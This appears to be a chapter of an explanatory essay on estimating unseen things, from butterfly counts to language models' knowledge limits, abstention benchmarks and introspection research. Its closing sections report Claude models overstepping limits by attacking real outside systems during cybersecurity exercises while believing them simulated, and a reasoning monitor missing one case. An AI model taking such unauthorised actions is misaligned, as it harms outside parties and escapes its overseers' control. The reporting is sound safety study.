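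Predictions further ahead depend on an assumption about how many very rare species there are. Fisher's pattern predicts 123 new butterfly species in four more years, 176 in eight and 233 in sixteen. *Empirical Bayes* calls such projections "educated guessing" because Fisher chose the pattern for mathematical convenience.

### No upper limit

Efron and Thisted also asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving works. They searched by computer for the vocabularies that would yield the fewest and the most new words while closely fitting the observed counts.

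| Amount of new text (known works = 1) | Fewest new words | Most new words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,205 | 11,732 |
| 3 | 23,828 | 29,411 |
| 10 | 34,640 | 86,600 |
| 20 | 35,530 | 167,454 |
| Unlimited | 35,554 | No limit |

Shakespeare therefore probably knew at least 35,000 more words than he used, but the counts cannot give a maximum. Suppose he knew a million extra words, each so rare that he had a one in a million chance of using it in a body of work this size. On average, one of them would appear in his known works, and adding it to the 14,376 words he used only once would make too small a difference to notice.

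An excellent fit to the data does not establish the total number of species. Fisher's pattern matched Shakespeare's word counts very closely but implied that his vocabulary was infinite, so Efron and Thisted knew that the model "must ultimately fail."

The chance of meeting something new is much easier to estimate than the number of new things that exist. By the Good-Turing rule, words Shakespeare never used would make up about 1.6 percent of any further writing by him, although they may outnumber the words he did use. A collector can likewise have good evidence that the next specimen will almost certainly belong to a known species without having any evidence that the list of species is complete. Even a sample with no singletons, for which the rule gives a chance of zero, could come from a population with many extremely rare species.

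### What the trap cannot catch

A species that never enters the trap has a λ of zero. It does not change the number of species caught once, twice or three times, so it does not change the prediction. The prediction can still be accurate, because a second period with the same trap will not catch the species either. The collector is like the surveyors who measure triangles in one small part of a cylinder. More trapping improves the estimate of what the trap will catch, but it cannot reveal species that never enter the trap.

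Corbet was aware of the problem. He noted that butterfly collections from equatorial forests usually have few of the species that fly at dusk. His co-author C. B. Williams caught 15,609 moths in four years with a light trap in England, and Corbet thought these gave an accurate picture only of the moths attracted to light. A collector can check for such gaps by using a different kind of trap or going out at a different hour, but has to think of doing so.

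The first period must also be typical of the second. Efron and Thisted said that their estimates would not hold if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare were all business letters. In Eriksson's more extreme example, all the animals live in one cave. An expedition finds either all of them or none, so one that has not found the cave cannot estimate how many animals are in it.

### Outcomes with no slot

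Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, treats unseen species as one case of the wider problem of reasoning about "an outcome for which no slot has been provided". The usual rules of probability require a list of outcomes in advance. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, for example, says that if there are k possible kinds and we have seen one of them n times in N observations, the chance of seeing that kind next is (n + 1)/(N + k). With two kinds, this is the rule the gambler used for her coin.

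In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more slot, for a kind not yet seen:

chance of known kind j = (n + 1)/(N + k + 1), and chance of a new kind = 1/(N + k + 1).

Zabell shows that these probabilities are consistent by describing an urn that produces them. The urn starts with one black ball and k balls of different colours. After drawing a coloured ball, we put it back with another of the same colour. After drawing the black ball, we put it back with a ball of an entirely new colour. Someone who knew of two kinds of bird and then saw seven birds would give the next bird a 1 in 10 chance of being a new kind.

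De Morgan's rule does not use the number of singletons. If Corbet had started with no known species, the rule would have put the chance that his next butterfly was a new species at 1 in 9,032, over a hundred times lower than the Good-Turing estimate. Zabell's more general version allows the black ball to have more weight than the others. A weight of about 120 would match the Good-Turing estimate for Corbet's collection, but nothing in the urn model determines which weight to choose.

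Zabell also explains how someone can have coherent probabilities for kinds they have never thought of. Someone who doesn't know that pandas exist can still assign a probability to "the third animal will be unlike the first two", though not to "the third animal will be a giant panda". They only need to consider which observations belong together, so they don't need a list of named kinds.

These methods still require the reasoner to recognise a new kind as new. Corbet could compare an unfamiliar butterfly with his other specimens and see that it differed. He already had the concept of a butterfly species and lacked only examples. A missing variable can be harder to recognise. Someone who classifies every hour as rainy or dry could record a million hours without finding a third kind, and nothing in the records would show that wind had been left out.

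### Learning from past surprises

A person can also count surprises instead of species. *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2013) starts from the result that, under the standard logical interpretations of belief and awareness, a person cannot believe that there are propositions they are unaware of, although some of the richer logics of unawareness allow this. Grant and Quiggin argue that a person with limited powers of reasoning can still find inductive support for the idea that such propositions exist. The person has discovered things in the past that they had not considered, and other people are often unaware of things that the person knows about. Unless the person has some reason to think they are special, they are probably in the same position as those other people.

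Suppose an engineer has built 20 bridges and, on eight of them, met a problem that nobody had foreseen. Laplace's rule gives a chance of (8 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 41 percent, that the next bridge will bring another unforeseen problem. The engineer cannot say what the problem will be, but can set aside money and time for it. Grant and Quiggin use the idea similarly in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), where they interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unpleasant surprises.

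The main objection is that the record of surprises may not be representative. If the next bridge uses a new material, the first 20 may be as poor a guide to it as Shakespeare's plays are to his business letters. The engineer may also have learned from the eight problems, in which case 41 percent is too high. On the other hand, the record includes only problems that somebody noticed, so it omits faults that have not yet caused visible damage, just as a trapping survey omits species that avoid the trap. Kyle Stanford's argument from the history of science has the same difficulty, because historians can list only the alternatives that scientists eventually thought of.

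These objections weaken any exact figure more than they weaken the general conclusion. Someone who has often been surprised has good reason to expect more surprises in similar situations, even if they can't say how many. A record without surprises is harder to interpret. The tribe that performs its ritual before every dawn has never been surprised, but it also hasn't tried skipping the ritual. Its best evidence that its model has boundaries might come from meeting a neighbouring tribe that was equally sure of a different ritual.

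## Language models and the limits of what they know

Corbet's butterfly counts could not include species that avoided his traps. A language model, a program that predicts text, has a similar limit in time. Its developers collect a vast body of writing and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives a high probability to each next word in that writing. Further training on conversations and on tasks with checkable answers turns it into an assistant. The collection must end on some date, usually months before release, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. Later events lie outside the model's boundary unless someone supplies information about them.

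A language model is complete because it gives a probability for every possible continuation of any text. It can produce an answer about last week as fluently as one about Napoleon.

Some inputs could reveal to a language model that time has passed since its training cutoff. Developers often include the current date in the model's instructions, and a user may mention a recent event or paste in a dated article. Even without such clues, a model could infer that it is probably being used after its cutoff, because its training text describes people using earlier models after theirs. Grant and Quiggin's reasoner learns from other people's unawareness in much the same way. The model would then have detected that it is missing something without identifying what.

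A language model can decline to answer a question, which researchers call abstention. It might also recognise that an input is unlike its training data, or report correctly on its own internal states. These are separate abilities, and evidence that a model has one is not evidence that it has the others.

### New items in an old game

The video game Minecraft regularly gains new items, which makes it convenient for testing knowledge cutoffs. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used 300 questions about features that the game's wiki first documented after March 2025, and 700 about older material. It tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models answered with no documents, with five passages from an old copy of the wiki, or with those passages plus up to two more searches.

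| | Admitted not knowing (new features) | Accuracy (older material) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and so provided 0 points, then suggested golden horse armour instead. Gemma 4 31B gave the only answer counted as correct. It pointed out that its passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, and that it would need information on whether copper armour existed.

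Qwen treated something missing from its sources as if it did not exist. Without documents, 8 of the 13 models correctly admitted ignorance significantly less often when they used extended reasoning, frequently giving a denial instead. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting ignorance.

The instructions did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the model. A reminder might prevent many denials, but Thakur and colleagues did not test this. The finding about reasoning also depends on counting denials as errors.

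### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces many invented facts to the first stage of training. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them.

1. Some people's birthdays appear exactly once in the training text. By the Good-Turing rule, the share of such facts estimates how often a new question will concern someone whose birthday does not appear at all.
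2. For those people the model has no useful information, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.
3. This stage of training rewards the model for matching the text's probabilities. Since the text gives dates, a well-calibrated model gives dates too, and for these people they are nearly always wrong.

If s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples, then with at least 99 percent probability

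error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point. If 20 percent of the facts appear once, a perfectly calibrated model will therefore be wrong on at least 18.9 percent of such questions.

Invented facts are still avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise printed "I don't know" would never invent one, but it would be a badly calibrated model of text.

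Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

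Kalai and colleagues propose telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and one with a 95 percent chance has an expected score of 0.5. The proposal should discourage guesses that a model itself considers unlikely to be right. It would do less to prevent confident errors, and they list questions unlike the training data as a separate source of mistakes.

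### Questions with the answer removed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to test whether 20 models abstain when a question can't be answered. One question gives a dog's dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give it, without stating the dog's weight. Others are mathematics and science problems from which the researchers deleted facts needed for the solution. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than their counterparts without it, and sometimes gave a definite answer after writing that they were uncertain.

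One model's developers released a copy from each stage of its training. The stage that rewarded checkable right answers made the model abstain less often, which fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation.

The models in that study are now old. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. One version of each question offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one.

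| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically clear only for Fable 5.1 and Astra. The abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a model notices that something is missing.

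Lack of knowledge does not explain why Sol almost never abstained when the right answer was missing from the options. A model cannot be expected to notice the absence of an answer it doesn't know, but the published rates imply that Sol chose the right answer to more than half of the questions when it was available. Astra answered only 37 percent of the questions that had a right option, but about 90 percent of those answers were right. No specialist checked the questions, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

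Training a model to abstain can simply make it answer less often. In the Minecraft test, such training raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 36 to 89 percent, but the model then attempted only 44 percent of the questions that had answers.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to build a detector that flags inputs unlike the model's training data. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can learn to do this in general. A detector normally has only familiar examples to learn from. If an unfamiliar source can produce some of the same inputs as the familiar one, the detector cannot learn from those examples which source a new input came from.

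The same work gave conditions under which detection can be learned. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the unfamiliar ones never coincide with the familiar ones, a flexible enough detector could memorise the familiar inputs and reject everything else. The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector, but not a useful one for a restricted problem.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises the methods used in practice. Many take a classifier trained for another purpose and flag inputs it is uncertain about. But a classifier that separates cats from dogs is uncertain when a picture is hard to classify as one or the other. It may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat, even though it was trained on cats, and confident about an aeroplane that shares enough features with one of the animals. Other methods measure how far an input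 lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal representation, but the classifier learned that representation to separate cats from dogs. The paper argues that larger models and more data do not fix the mismatch.

Events after a model's training cutoff are an especially hard case, because a question about them can look ordinary and use only common words, such as "copper", "horse" and "armour". Researchers often substitute invented concepts for unfamiliar real ones, since no training text can have explained an invented concept. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones.

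### Errors that internal states reveal

A model's internal states sometimes contain information about its errors that does not reach its answers. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from those states whether an answer is right. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison by Hadas Orgad and colleagues. For one model on one set of questions, a probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

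The probes transferred poorly to other sets of questions, so they had probably learned signs of error specific to each kind of question. A probe also needs examples that someone has marked right or wrong, so it is a check from outside the model.

Newer studies compare what models register internally with what they write. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but often fail to abstain. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96 percent of the claims when they appeared alone and 10 percent when they appeared inside a task. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, fell from 99 to 80 percent.

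The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, so part of the drop is obedience. Chen and colleagues also examined the internal states of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 134 false claims that it had corrected when they stood alone but not when they appeared in a task. The model assigned the false words similarly low probabilities in both settings. Shifting its internal states towards those that accompany a correction restored up to 58 percent of the missing corrections.

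Agolli argues that a model should not automatically drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. In an invented example, the self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases but wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion the model would otherwise keep. The model keeps conclusions partly because of an internal signal that the self-assessment cannot use, so many of the self-assessment's mistakes occur where the two disagree. Agolli recommends having disputed conclusions verified externally, but notes that nobody has shown that any current system works like the example.

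### Noticing an injected concept

It is hard to test whether a model can report its own internal states, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a way around this that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025.

1. Record the model's internal activity while it processes text in capital letters, and subtract its activity on ordinary text. The difference represents the concept "all caps".
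2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into it, and ask whether it notices one.
3. On some trials, add the recorded pattern to its internal activity while it answers.

At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They produced almost no false alarms. The models often reported the injection before the concept had affected any of their words, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own output.

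In later work, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models and measured how often the models detected an injection and how often they correctly named the concept. At the best position for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of the injections but correctly named only 13.9 percent. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but cannot reliably identify it.

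Even detecting an injected thought may be less impressive than it looks. In one setting, the model with the injection also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. These false claims were less common than reports of an injected thought, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain the whole effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether a model that detects an injection represents its own state or merely responds to an irregularity and reports it.

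Other results suggest that 20 percent understates what models can do. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that the signal appears in the middle of the network and weakens before the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which light additional training raised detection to 95.5 percent and correct naming to 71.2 percent, with no false alarms. However, that training may have created a mechanism specific to the task instead of revealing a general ability.

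An injected concept also adds something to the model's internal activity, but a fact missing from the training data does not necessarily disturb it. A model that detected every injection could therefore still miss every gap in its knowledge.

### Evidence that the surroundings were real

In four incidents disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access to the real internet. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this false belief. It added that such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence against a simulation.

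Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this account. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. It now thought the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

Claude Mythos 5 clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1 percent of its steps. Researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not seen the earlier statement that everything was simulated. The researchers also asked the copies directly, whereas the original model often did not address the question.

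Replays with edited evidence make a stronger case for bias. When researchers added signs that the target was real at one point, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. When they stated explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original course, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to continue.

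Mythos 5 had also interpreted real websites as part of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". A perfect simulation would look exactly like the real internet, so almost any observation fits this hypothesis, just as it could fit the idea that the surveyors' land repeats every 40 km.

People with stable errors ignore the evidence against them because they see no reason to look. An internal research model in another of the incidents looked at the evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. It tested whether its surroundings were real, found genuine security certificates and some oddities, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It classed 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a fresh copy classed 66 percent as real. In replays, it reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped,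 but when researchers replayed the run from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack.

Anthropic also used tools that translate Mythos 5's internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the steps where the model referred to a simulation, the translation included a suggestion, absent from the model's written output, that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain made-up details.

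In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show how they would weigh evidence that an environment was real.

### What outside checks add

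Retrieval helped in the Minecraft test even though the old wiki contained nothing about the new items. A passage listing four kinds of horse armour made it easier to notice that copper was missing. But further searches returned more passages about similar things. GPT-OSS 120B first responded that it had no information about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then answered using a passage about Magma Cubes, much as the visual system fills in the blind spot from its surroundings.

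A model can get an answer it lacks from an up-to-date source, but it has to consult that source. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools they would need for 1,076 tasks, and scored how closely each choice matched the right set. GPT-4o scored 99 percent on tasks that required outside tools but 24 percent on tasks it could do unaided. A model that always asked for tools would show the same pattern, so the 99 percent is poor evidence that GPT-4o can tell where its own abilities end. GPT-5 scored 97 percent on the tasks that required tools and 94 percent on those that didn't, which is much better evidence. But when GPT-5 was free to act, its score on the tasks that needed no tools fell to 59 percent because it used tools anyway.

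Separate classifiers can catch mistakes that a model does not report, but they need information from outside the model's own account. Anthropic found that classifiers built to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it relied on the reasoning it was supposed to check and classified the environment as simulated.
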